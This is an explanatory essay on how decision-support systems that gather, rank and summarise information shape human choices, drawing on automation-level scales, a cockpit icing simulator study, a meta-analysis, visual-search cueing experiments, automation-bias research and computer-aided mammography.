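# How AI that only gathers, ranks and summarises information shapes human decisions

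## Automating information but not the choice

Decision-support systems are computer systems that gather, rank or summarise information for a person who then makes a choice. Hospitals, airlines, courts and employers use them, and AI has added written summaries to the older scores, lists and warning lights. Organisations often adopt these systems as a compromise in which software processes the information and a person still makes the decision. Some proposals for very capable AI take this compromise to its limit by restricting the system to answering questions. Whether the compromise works depends on how much of the decision is still open when the person makes it.

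When a patient has a high fever and falling blood pressure, someone has to take the readings, send blood to the laboratory and find the old records. Someone then has to work out what it all means, perhaps that the patient has an infection of the bloodstream. A doctor chooses the drug and dose, and someone gives it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into the same four parts: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A bedside monitor automates acquisition, software that turns the readings into a probability of infection automates analysis, a program that proposes an antibiotic automates selection, and an infusion pump automates implementation. Acquisition and analysis make up the information stage of a decision.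 The decision stage begins when a person or a machine recommends or picks an option.

### Levels within each stage

Each of the four functions can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A hospital can automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the doctor, or let the doctor's own diagnosis trigger an automatic order. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of software that carries out the user's chosen action with full autonomy, but then only suggests an insight the user might draw from the data. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) recommends that designers of medical AI choose the degree of automation independently for each of the four activities.

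The usual scale of automation levels is older than the division into stages. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up its ten steps in 1978, and a version appears in *Automation*, a chapter of design standards that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 2003. The table below follows that version, numbers the steps from the bottom, and gives an invented hospital example for each.

| Level | What the system does | In the doctor's case |
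|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The doctor picks a drug unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists every antibiotic in stock |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | The screen lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The screen shows one drug and dose |
| 5 | Executes an action if the user approves | The order goes out when the doctor presses "confirm" |
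| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | The order goes out after a minute unless she cancels |
| 7 | Executes, then informs the user | The order goes out and a notice follows |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the user only on request | She learns of the order if she opens the log |
| 9 | Executes, and informs the user only if the system's own rules call for it | She gets a notice only in cases that the software rates as unusual |
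| 10 | Acts without human intervention | The pump starts and nobody hears of it |

The scale measures how much of the choosing and acting the machine does, but not how much it does to gather and present information beforehand. A computer at level 1 offers no help in choosing an antibiotic, yet it may have fetched every reading and produced the only summary the doctor has time to read. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), by an expert panel of the US National Research Council, had already included a separate scale for information. A system counted as highly automated if it could filter data, distribute it, transform it, attach estimates of confidence, run integrity checks and respond to users' requests. A system with some of these functions counted as intermediate, and one with none as low.

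Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". A critique on the STS Roundtable website quotes him and objects that a single scale can represent only situations in which more automation brings less human control. Information automation is the clearest exception. For example, a good monitor gives a doctor more control over the treatment because she can see what the last dose did.

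### Why the information stage looked safe

Engineers had several reasons to think that a machine could do nearly all of the gathering and analysing while a person stayed in charge. The National Research Council panel defined the automation of decisions as the extent to which a system constrains the controller's choices, and a system that only informs appears to constrain nothing. The panel also assumed that a human controller must be able to step in when software fails, and even take over by hand. People who still choose each action have a reason to keep following what is going on. Later experiments gave this some support, since the harm from a failing aid rises most sharply when automation goes from analysing information to selecting the action.

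Another reason to automate the information stage was that the panel wanted automation to make up for human limits. Nobody can keep forty laboratory values in mind at four in the morning. A mistake at this stage also doesn't harm anyone directly, because a false reading has no effect until the doctor acts on it, and she can first check it against the patient in front of her.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging automation mainly by its effect on human performance. Their secondary tests included its reliability and the consequences of the resulting decisions. Their advice on air traffic control draws on the 1998 report, which Parasuraman and Wickens helped to edit. The report's panel recommended reliable, high-level automation for acquiring, integrating and presenting information. It accepted high levels of decision automation for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk. Where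 uncertainty and risk are greater, the panel wrote, decision automation "should not proceed beyond the level of suggesting a preferred decision/action alternative".

That sentence allows machines in dangerous settings to do more than inform. A system that suggests one preferred action is at level 4, well inside the decision stage, so a hospital computer could show a single drug and dose for a dying patient and still comply. The panel also allowed higher levels if the design prevented loss of vigilance, situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening), manual skill and teamwork. The report is slightly inconsistent about where these safeguards become necessary. In the chapter of recommendations they apply "above" the level of suggestion, but in the National Research Council summary they apply "at or above" it, which would include the bare suggestion too.

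The panel evidently worried that people would approve suggestions without checking them. It advised that when a machine narrows the options to a few, and especially when it proposes only one, the human should carry out the action by hand or by voice, because doing so encourages them to review the recommendation.

The FAA adopted the ceiling almost word for word in 2003. Elsewhere in the same chapter it asked for decision aids that provide "data for making judgments rather than commands". Yet its guidance on information automation advises storing and prioritising long lists so as "to minimize the number of decision alternatives". The motive is sensible, since operators under pressure cannot read long lists, but this advice is about options, even though it appears under information automation. The panel also lists filtering first among its information functions. If a filter removes the best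 antibiotic from a doctor's list before she sees it, she has fewer options to choose from, and a scale that measures constraints only at the moment of choosing will not capture that loss.

### How a display can shape a choice

A *status display* shows the state of things and leaves the response to the user, as in "blood pressure 84/50, falling for two hours". A *command display* shows what to do, as in "start fluids now". The difference depends partly on the setting. Suppose a hospital's protocol requires one particular drug within the hour for any patient with a probable bloodstream infection. A status display that reads "infection probable" then works almost as a command, because the protocol already specifies the treatment.

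*Selection* means determining which facts, cases or options a person sees. For example, a records viewer that opens on the past five years leaves out a severe reaction to penicillin seven years ago. Selection also happens openly at level 3 of the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of software that shares the work of exploring data with its user, describes systems that narrow the possible actions and offer the user a "strategically curated set". The user may choose freely within the set, but whoever wrote the rule for curating it has already made part of the choice.

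*Framing* changes the wording, emphasis or order of facts without changing the facts themselves. A doctor may feel differently about a drug described as curing ninety patients in a hundred than about the same drug described as failing to cure ten.

A *cue* is a mark or alert that directs attention to one item among many, such as a red flag beside one of forty laboratory values. The FAA recommends cues for the most important information when the display must update quickly, so that users take it in first, but warns that an invalid cue may have significant negative effects. A flag saves time because readers look there first, but they do so whether or not the flag is right.

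*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's alerts, or the absence of them, instead of checking other evidence. For example, a doctor might skip all forty values because none has a red flag. The FAA suggests displaying automated and non-automated sources with equal prominence, so that users can look for evidence both for and against the machine's output. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, studies of level 4 systems conflict on whether experts in a field show automation bias at all, so a system's level doesn't reliably predict how its users will behave.

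### Formal and effective authority

*Formal authority* is the recognised right to make the final choice. The doctor has it, since she signs the order and answers for it. Most schemes for dividing work between people and machines start from this right. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), for example, lists twenty arrangements, ten with a human decision-maker and ten with an AI one, and grades the support a human may get from the AI as low, medium or high.

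*Effective authority* is how far the outcome changes when one party's contribution changes and the facts stay the same. It calls for a different kind of evidence from a job description or a signature. Hold the facts fixed, change what the machine shows, and see whether the decision changes. In symbols, let F stand for the facts of the case and m for the machine's display, and let p(F, m) be the share of doctors who choose a given drug. The effect of replacing display m₁ with display m₂ is then

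p(F, m₂) − p(F, m₁).

Suppose 70% of doctors choose a drug after reading one summary of a patient's record, and 45% choose it after reading another summary of the same record. Changing the summary has lowered the share who choose the drug by 25 percentage points, even though the doctors had full formal authority over the decision.

F must include all the facts of the case, even those that never reached the screen. Otherwise the test would treat the machine's selection of facts as a change in the facts themselves, and would not measure its effect. The size of the result also depends on which two displays are compared, and almost any display will seem to have a large effect when compared with an absurd one. An average can hide changes in individual decisions, because ten doctors who switch to the drug and ten who switch away from it cancel out. A large effect from the display does not mean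 that the doctor has little influence, since changing the doctor and keeping the display may alter the decision just as much.

The National Research Council panel warned of confusion between "perceived and actual authority" under schemes that would give pilots more say over their own flight paths, and it wanted authority to stay unambiguously on the ground. It feared that a pilot and an air traffic controller might each misjudge who had the right to decide. The problem in the hospital is slightly different. Everyone may agree that the doctor decides, but a different summary would still have led to a different prescription. Some of the effective authority then belongs to the people who designed the summary or set its thresholds, and they may never have heard of the patient.

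### Informing and steering

Information should influence a decision when the facts warrant it. A laboratory result that shows a resistant strain of bacteria, for example, ought to change the prescription. Influence becomes steering when the facts do not warrant it or the person cannot detect it. The test above cannot distinguish steering from informing on its own, because a better summary can also change the decision while the facts of the case stay the same. Many doctors will switch drugs, for instance, if the old penicillin reaction is added to the summary. Judging the change requires a further standard, such as the choice the same doctor would make with the whole record and enough time to read it. A change of display informs her if it brings her closer to that choice, and steers her if it pulls her away from it or moves her through wording alone.

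This standard is often hard to apply. When the truth comes out later, as when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis, observers can check which display led to better decisions. But if the choice depends on values, such as how much pain is worth a few more months of life, careful doctors with the full record may still disagree, and no outcome will show who was right. Even then, observers can show that the wording influenced the doctors' decisions.

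A machine's errors tend to do less harm at the information stage than at the decision stage, but its influence is harder to notice. A doctor who distrusts a recommendation can discount it, but she cannot discount a record she was never shown, and she cannot tell from a ranked list how another rule would have ordered it. The FAA asks for systems that indicate when data are incomplete, missing, uncertain or invalid, and for a way to check what went into them. These protections are useful against a broken sensor or a failed download, but they do little about a filter that works as its designer intended. The records viewer that opens on the past five years has no missing data to flag, because the penicillin entry is still in the archive and is hidden only because it is two years older than the cutoff.

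## Cockpit icing displays that report the aircraft's state or tell the pilot what to do

Pilots who fly into ice face a problem like the doctor's, but have much less time to solve it. Ice changes the shape of the wings and tail, and once enough has built up, the pilot can lose control of the aircraft within seconds. A cockpit computer could help by reporting where the ice is or by telling the pilot how to respond. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and B. O. Schroeder published a simulator experiment that compared these two kinds of display. In the experiment, wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports, but pilots with a wrong status report still flew worse than pilots with no aid.

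### Ice on the wing and ice on the tail

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The airflow separates from the upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. Ice makes this happen at a shallower angle than the pilot expects. Pilots usually recover by lowering the nose and adding power.

The tail can stall too, and the recovery is nearly the reverse of that for a wing stall. On most aircraft the horizontal tail pushes downwards, which stops the nose from dropping. If ice stalls the tail, that push fails and the nose pitches down without any command from the pilot. Extended flaps add to the load on the tail, so the danger is greatest on the approach to landing. To recover, the pilot has to pull back on the controls and retract the flaps. A pilot who mistakes a tail stall for a wing stall will push the nose further down close to the ground, and one who makes the opposite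 mistake will pull a stalled wing to an even steeper angle.

Pilots often lack the evidence to tell the two apart. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the research programme that included the experiment. Its researchers surveyed pilots at nine regional airlines, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. The researchers had sent out 6,407 questionnaires, so the replies may not represent regional pilots in general. Looking for ice is not always enough, because pilots cannot always see the tailplane, especially at night.

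The programme set out to use the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. Software would compare the aircraft's behaviour with that of an ice-free aircraft, estimate how badly the ice had degraded it, and show the result to the crew. It would also operate the de-icing equipment and, in severe cases, restrict the manoeuvres a pilot could fly. Such a system could warn of tail ice before anyone saw it, but the crew would have few ways to check the warning. Access to the underlying data, which the FAA recommends, would not help much, because raw readings of hinge forces and pitch rates would mean little to most pilots in the last minutes of a flight.

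### An aid that was right 70% of the time

Sarter and Schroeder randomly divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed the appropriate response. Every pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a motion simulator, with ice on the wing in eight, ice on the tail in eight and no ice in four. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

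The simulator shook the airframe or the controls much as real icing would, so pilots in all three groups had some evidence that didn't come from a screen. Pilots with an aid had good reason to use that evidence, because the aid's information was right only 70% of the time.

The two displays differed less than their names suggest, because a pilot who knows the procedures and reads that the ice is on the tail also knows what to do about it. Bragg and colleagues write that a command display spares the crew the step of choosing an action once they have a diagnosis. That step is short when a diagnosis has only one accepted response, as under the hospital protocol.

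When the information was accurate, both displays helped pilots handle the ice better than pilots without an aid. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than unaided pilots, especially if they had the command display or the icing condition was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues chart a stall rate of 30.00% without an aid, 18.08% with accurate information and 88.89% with inaccurate information. These rates combine the two displays, so they don't show how much worse pilots did with inaccurate commands than with inaccurate status reports.

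The experiment comes close to the test of effective authority described earlier, since the groups flew through the same simulated ice and differed only in what the screen showed. The experimenters had put the ice there themselves, so they knew which choice was right. All 27 pilots kept the controls throughout. The status group received no instructions, yet a false report about the ice made them fly worse than they would have with a blank screen.

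Commands probably do more harm because they let the pilot act before making a diagnosis. A pilot who reads "tail ice" still has to recall what tail ice requires, and may notice while doing so that the airframe is shaking instead of the controls. When the display gives the recovery itself, the pilot has less reason to ask where the ice is. Stall rates alone can't confirm this explanation, but it fits the greater harm in unfamiliar icing, where pilots would have had less knowledge of their own to check the display against.

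Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, thought that commands may be better when a pilot must respond immediately to something like a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They thought a status display may be better if the pilot has more time or if a wrong action would have very severe consequences. This advice is hard to apply to a tail stall at low altitude, because the pilot has only seconds to act and the wrong action could be fatal.

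Presenting information differently can also improve pilots' decisions without telling them what to do. In a web-based experiment by Vigeant-Langlois and Hansman, pilots made better decisions about icing with graphical displays than with the existing text reports. A vertical view of the conditions also improved their decisions.

### The accuracy an aid needs

Whether an imperfect aid is worth having depends on how often it is right and on how much it changes performance each time. Suppose that an accurate message improves performance by g points compared with no aid, and that a wrong message lowers it by l points. If the aid is right with probability p, its average effect is

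pg − (1 − p)l.

The aid is better than nothing only if this is above zero, which means

p > l/(g + l).

In this example with invented numbers, a command display gains 10 points when it is right, because it saves time, and loses 30 when it is wrong. It therefore helps on average only if its accuracy is above 30/(10 + 30), or 75%. A status display gains only 8 points when right but loses 12 when wrong, so it needs an accuracy above 12/(8 + 12), or 60%. The average effects at different accuracies are as follows.

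| Accuracy of the aid | Command display | Status display |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −6 | 0 |
| 70% | −2 | +2 |
| 75% | 0 | +3 |
| 90% | +6 | +6 |
| 95% | +8 | +7 |

With these numbers, an aid that is right 70% of the time helps as a status display but does harm as a command display. Command displays become the better choice once accuracy passes 90%. The case for status displays therefore weakens as the aid becomes more reliable.

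In the icing experiment, accurate information lowered the stall rate by 11.92 percentage points, and inaccurate information raised it by 58.89. The displays would therefore have had to be accurate about 83% of the time (58.89/70.81) to leave the stall rate unchanged. At their actual accuracy of 70%, these figures imply stalls in about 39% of cases, against 30% with no aid, so by this measure the pilots would have been safer without the displays. The 83% figure is only a rough estimate, because the calculation pools the status and command groups and assumes that the approaches with wrong information were otherwise no harder than the rest.

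The formula also treats g and l as fixed, but they probably aren't. A pilot who has seen 99 correct messages has less reason to check the hundredth, so the loss from a wrong message may grow as the aid becomes more reliable. Average accuracy can also mislead, because the relevant p is the accuracy in cases where people need help. An aid that is right 95% of the time about wing ice and 50% of the time about tail ice may have a respectable overall score, but it is right only half the time for a pilot with ice on the tail.

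### Air defence, targeting and flight plans

Crocoll and Coury found a similar result in 1990 when they compared status information with recommendations in a simulated air-defence task. Participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Wrong recommendations reduced their performance more than wrong status information did.

In a 2007 study of a military targeting task, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared one form of information automation with three forms of decision automation and varied how reliable the aid was. When the aid was usually right, its errors reduced accuracy more under decision automation than under information automation, but when it was wrong more often, its errors reduced accuracy under both. This supports the suspicion that l rises with reliability, at least for recommendations. It also means that a status display loses some of its advantage if the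 information is poor enough.

In 1994, Layton, Smith and McCoy examined the timing of advice by giving airline pilots software for planning a new route around bad weather. In one version, the pilots sketched routes and the computer worked out the consequences. Another let them set constraints, such as a limit on turbulence, and searched for a route that met them. A third proposed a complete route at the start. The computer's model of the weather was imperfect, and some of its proposals were poor. Pilots who saw a poor proposal early were more likely to accept it than pilots who had first explored routes themselves.

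All of these pilots had the same weather data and could reject the computer's route. The early proposal seems to have changed how they used the data, since a person who already has an acceptable plan has less reason to look for others. A recommendation can therefore affect how people use information as well as what they choose. To limit this effect, designers could withhold the recommendation until the user has looked at the alternatives, although a pilot in a stall has no time to do so.

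### Eighteen experiments and a proposed boundary

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it covered a later stage in the four-stage model described earlier or did more within a stage. They expected greater automation to improve routine work but make failures worse.

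The original papers rarely reported effect sizes in a comparable form, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, giving tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is +1 if performance always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent pattern. They averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero.

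| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work with the automation running properly | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual work after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and with worse performance after a breakdown. The result for situation awareness is weaker. Five experiments showed a loss, four no effect and two a gain, and the average was barely statistically significant. Ranks also don't show the size of an effect, so if people do better with a command display than with a status display, tau is +1 whether the difference is two points or forty.

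Onnasch and colleagues then looked for the point where the harm begins. Six of the experiments compared automation that analysed information with automation that helped to select an action. In these six, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues called the step from analysis to action selection a critical boundary. They advised that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if a return to manual work is a serious concern.

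The evidence for the −0.90 is weaker than the figure suggests. Only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a breakdown in the published table, with taus of −0.82 and −1. The other four, including the icing study, have none. Both experiments used student participants, and both were co-written by Onnasch and Manzey, who also wrote the meta-analysis with two others. Two experiments can't establish that the boundary holds across aviation, medicine and industry, though it may still be real, since the argument for it is plausible and the experiments on wrong advice found a similar pattern.

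A breakdown also differs from a wrong message. In the breakdown experiments, the automation stopped and people had to do its work by hand, often after relying on it for a long time. A display that reports ice on the wrong surface is still running and gives the pilot no sign of trouble. The meta-analysis used only the icing study's routine results, which had a tau of +1. The study's evidence that wrong commands hurt performance more than wrong status reports is therefore separate from the −0.34 and the −0.90, and neither figure measures that difference.

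Onnasch and colleagues concluded that each increase in automation, even below the boundary, seemed to add some risk when people had to return to manual work, though the largest increase in risk came with action selection. An information system that works well for years can leave its users with little practice at finding the information themselves.

### Whether the results apply to expert work

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the evidence comes mostly from students doing simple laboratory tasks. They looked separately at the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Automation correlated positively with routine performance only for the pilots in the icing study, where the correlation was +1. It was zero for air traffic controllers and for military personnel in futuristic scenarios,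 and −0.82 for other military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scope simulator. Greater automation of the operators' procedures had no effect on task performance, and situation awareness improved instead of declining as predicted.

They concluded that the levels of automation may be a faulty concept that more data will not fix. They think designers combine many automatic devices in ways that don't fit on one scale. They describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The anecdote is weak evidence about human performance, but it is relevant to whether engineers can use the scale.

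Jamieson and Skraaning were answering a position paper by David Kaber, who accepts that results from individual experiments conflict. By their account, he defends the levels as "handy" and as the best that researchers can currently offer designers, and he wants more detailed models. They doubt that more detail would improve the predictions, and they reject the idea that a poor model should stay in use until someone finds a replacement.

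Wickens has defended the general pattern. In their meta-analysis, he and Onnasch had already found no sign that expert participants gave different results, although only three of the experiments had used experts. In 2020 he, Onnasch and two other colleagues replied to a fuller account of the nuclear experiment. They argued that the experiment was not a proper test because it had no suitable measure of routine performance and assessed situation awareness inappropriately, but they agreed that complex workplaces need more research.

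The objection is strong against a general law and weaker against the icing result, because Sarter and Schroeder tested commercial pilots, not students, in a realistic simulator. But Jamieson and Skraaning's list can't show that experts are immune to failures, because it contains only one result for a return to manual work, the zero for air traffic controllers. The research still lacks experiments that give experts wrong information in one condition and wrong recommendations in another, on the same difficult task.

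### Recent work with AI

Much recent research on AI advice is about whether people accept or reject a recommendation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) looked at a wider range of information, in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating sepsis must balance fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and drugs that remove excess fluid, and the guidelines leave much of this to their judgement. After observing and interviewing six intensive care teams, the researchers gave 25 physicians complex cases and asked them to think aloud while using several AI interfaces.

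The interfaces contained eight kinds of AI information. Some reported facts about the case, such as unusual features of the patient, or what other doctors had done. Others recommended a plan. The researchers found that some kinds helped doctors resolve a contradiction in the evidence, some led them to consider an alternative, and some made them prefer a particular plan. The AI therefore influenced doctors well before it recommended anything, and counting how often they accepted its advice would have missed part of that influence.

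Thinking aloud reveals the reasons that people notice and are willing to voice. The study did not compare the accuracy of decisions made with information and with recommendations, so it can't provide a g or an l for either. But it suggests why average accuracy may be a poor guide. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that conventional AI tools may be least useful in the straightforward cases where they are most accurate, because experts don't need help with those. They add that none of the AI systems built to recommend sepsis treatments has entered practice, partly because the advice did not fit the way doctors make these decisions. A recommendation that doctors ignore doesn't affect the outcome, even if it might strongly influence a less experienced user.

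How an aid expresses its uncertainty also matters. The planned icing interface included a continuously updated estimate of its own reliability, so that pilots could judge when to trust it. *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (2025) compares binary cues, which show whether something is present, with likelihood cues, which show how probable it is. The results favour likelihood cues if a display can integrate them visually with the raw information, and binary cues otherwise. In a cockpit, that would mean using the drawing of the wing or tail to show the probability of ice. A percentage in a separate window might be less useful than a plain warning, even though it contains more information.

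One of the sepsis tools reversed the order that caused trouble in the flight-planning experiment. The doctor first selected a treatment plan, and the software then estimated the risk that the patient would need a second drug under that plan. It also showed how often similar patients had received the same treatment. The doctor got no instruction and could try several plans. The figure for similar patients is not quite neutral, though, because a doctor who learns that few colleagues chose her plan may change her mind, and whether she should depends on whether those colleagues were right.

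## Marked targets and marked medical scans

A cue marks one item among many, whereas the icing displays gave pilots a report or an instruction about the whole aircraft. Everything the cue leaves unmarked stays visible, unlike the options that a ranking or filter removes. A radiologist with a marked X-ray has the same image as a colleague without marks, but the marks still affect which cancers the radiologist finds, because nobody can examine every part of an image equally well in the time available.

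### How a mark changes a search

People who search a cluttered scene often have to inspect its objects one at a time. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) uses a simple model of this from the 1960s. Suppose a scene contains *N* objects, and a person needs *t* seconds to inspect each one and *a* seconds to respond. If the target is present, the person finds it about halfway through on average, so the search takes *a* + *tN*/2 seconds. If there is no target, the person must inspect every object, which takes *a* + *tN* seconds. A mark that is always right cuts the time to *a* + *t* seconds, however many objects there are.

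If a person searching 40 objects takes half a second to check each one and one second to respond, finding a target without help takes about 11 seconds on average, and establishing that there isn't one takes 21. A correct mark on the target reduces the 11 seconds to 1.5. The largest possible saving comes when nothing is marked, if the person assumes there is no target and skips the 21-second search.

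That inference is often reasonable. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, and that software marks the scans of 54 of them and of 5% of the healthy women. Before the software runs, a woman's chance of having cancer is 1 in 167. If her scan has no mark, her chance is about 1 in 1,600, so the missing mark is good evidence that she is healthy. But six women with cancer have unmarked scans, and a radiologist who stops looking at unmarked scans will miss all six.

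In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked the eyes of people with no medical training as they searched for targets in noisy images. For some of them, a computer marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distracting shapes. These people looked at a smaller share of each image than people without marks. In the first experiment, the marks improved performance overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they would have without the system. In a second experiment, where the marks helped people identify targets instead of locating them, people again looked at less of the image but did not miss significantly more unmarked targets.

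### Arrows in a simulated battlefield

A soldier's helmet display can cue the wearer with an arrow pointing towards a suspected enemy. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) tested such arrows on eight civilians and eight army personnel. The participants sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on its walls and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. When the target came into view, a frame replaced the arrow.

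A tenth of the trials also included a nuclear device near a tank or a soldier. The device never had an arrow, but the researchers made it stand out more from the background than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority. Participants found the device 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, who had no arrow, and 53% of the time when it was near a tank that had one.

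The arrows pointed correctly to the tanks, so false information didn't cause this loss of 19 percentage points. Participants seem to have stopped searching too soon. They could report only one object per trial, so someone who followed the arrow and reported the tank had finished the trial, and may never have looked at the more important object within 15 degrees of it.

In this comparison, tanks always had arrows and soldiers never did, so some of the difference in results could come from the appearance of a tank. The mines allow a cleaner test because only half of them had arrows. Participants found the marked mines much faster, but they also found nearly all the unmarked ones. A mine was always the only target in its trial, and the search continued until the participant reported something. So when a target was alone in this experiment, the lack of an arrow mainly slowed the search. Participants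 often missed the nuclear device when it was near any other target, and they missed it more often when that target had an arrow.

*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003), a later study by the same group, compared helmet and handheld displays for showing cues to soldiers. When the display was uncluttered, the helmet helped people find cued targets because they didn't have to look down, but it didn't help them find uncued ones. When the helmet also displayed irrelevant information, people found targets less well than with the handheld display. For the high-priority targets, Warden reports that the study found people neglected uncued objects more with the more immersive display.

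A less trustworthy cue may leave people more alert to everything else. In *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, Yeh, Wickens and colleagues (2001) made the cues less precise. Participants trusted these cues less and spread their attention more widely when the aid failed unexpectedly. In another 2001 experiment, which Warden describes, participants neglected uncued targets less when the cues were unreliable, but they still accepted a wrongly cued object as the target 40% of the time. These results suggest that designers who improve a cue should expect its users to search less elsewhere, though making cues worse would not be a sensible remedy.

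Newer experiments cast some doubt on the size of the problem. Warden had people look for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a rarer, more important target that never had one. The three experiments used a wide desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. In all three, cues made people faster and more accurate at finding the routine target. People also missed the important target more often when the routine one had a cue, but the difference was not statistically significant in any experiment, or when Warden pooled all three (p = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval for the pooled difference runs from 1 percentage point fewer misses to 10 more. This range includes zero and is well below the 19 points found in 1998, although the tasks were different and the important target appeared in only a few trials.

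### Events that the aid did not announce

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on what happens when an aid overlooks something. In a simple flight simulation, 80 students kept a symbol on a moving circle with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid was good but fallible, and that the gauges and map were always right.

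The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts, or 41%, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18, or 3%. Both groups had the same gauges, and anyone who kept watching them could have caught every event.

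The aid also recommended what to do, so it was closer to a command display than to a simple mark. But the extra misses came from the students' habit of waiting for an alert. Bad advice can't explain them, because the aid displayed nothing for the six unannounced events.

The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. They got about 11 more events right when the aid was correct, about two fewer when it gave no alert, and about four fewer when its instruction was wrong. The aid made them far worse at noticing whatever it missed, but someone who saw only the totals would conclude that it had made them better monitors.

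Overconfidence in the aid doesn't fully explain this. The students who used the aid relied on it even though they guessed that it had announced only 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they had left the monitoring to the aid.

Professional pilots can also act against their own stated standards. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. The pilots later said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

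Skitka's team also tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some students learned that they must verify the aid's instructions. Others learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither these measures nor a second crew member significantly reduced the number of missed events. Teaching students about the errors did reduce how often they followed a wrong instruction, from 3.84 times out of six with ordinary training to 2.59.

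The "Verify" prompt failed because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. It could remind students to check a false alert, but not to look for an event that triggered no alert. The result for the second crew member is more worrying, because hospitals also rely on a second person to catch what the first one missed, and that works less well if both wait for the same machine. However, the second student was also busy with multiplication problems and was not a trained monitor.

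### Computer marks on mammograms

Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast. Screening programmes use it on women without symptoms, and radiologists find cancer in only about five to seven of every thousand. From the late 1990s, American clinics bought computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on the images. Most of a radiologist's screening work is confirming that there is no cancer, so the software could save the most time when it marks nothing.

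In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi and colleagues studied what happens when CAD software is wrong. Twenty readers examined 60 cases with the software's output. Half of the cases had cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong on half of the cancers. Another 19 readers examined the same cases without the software. The readers with the software found a smaller share of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The test cases were much harder for the software than ordinary screening would be, so the result shows how marks can do harm but is weak evidence of how often they do.

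An example with invented numbers shows why the proportion of marked cancers matters so much. Suppose a reader finds 7 of 10 cancers unaided. With marks, the reader finds 90% of the marked cancers and 40% of the unmarked ones. If the software marks k of the 10 cancers, the reader finds

0.9k + 0.4(10 − k) = 4 + 0.5k.

If the software marks 8 of the 10 cancers, the reader finds 8.0. If it marks 5, as in a test set like Alberdi's, the reader finds 6.5, which is worse than having no software. The software has to mark 6 for the reader to do as well as without it. The formula for the icing displays gives the same answer. Marking a cancer raises its chance of being found by 20 percentage points, and leaving it unmarked lowers that chance by 30, so the break-even share is 30/(20 + 30), or 60%.

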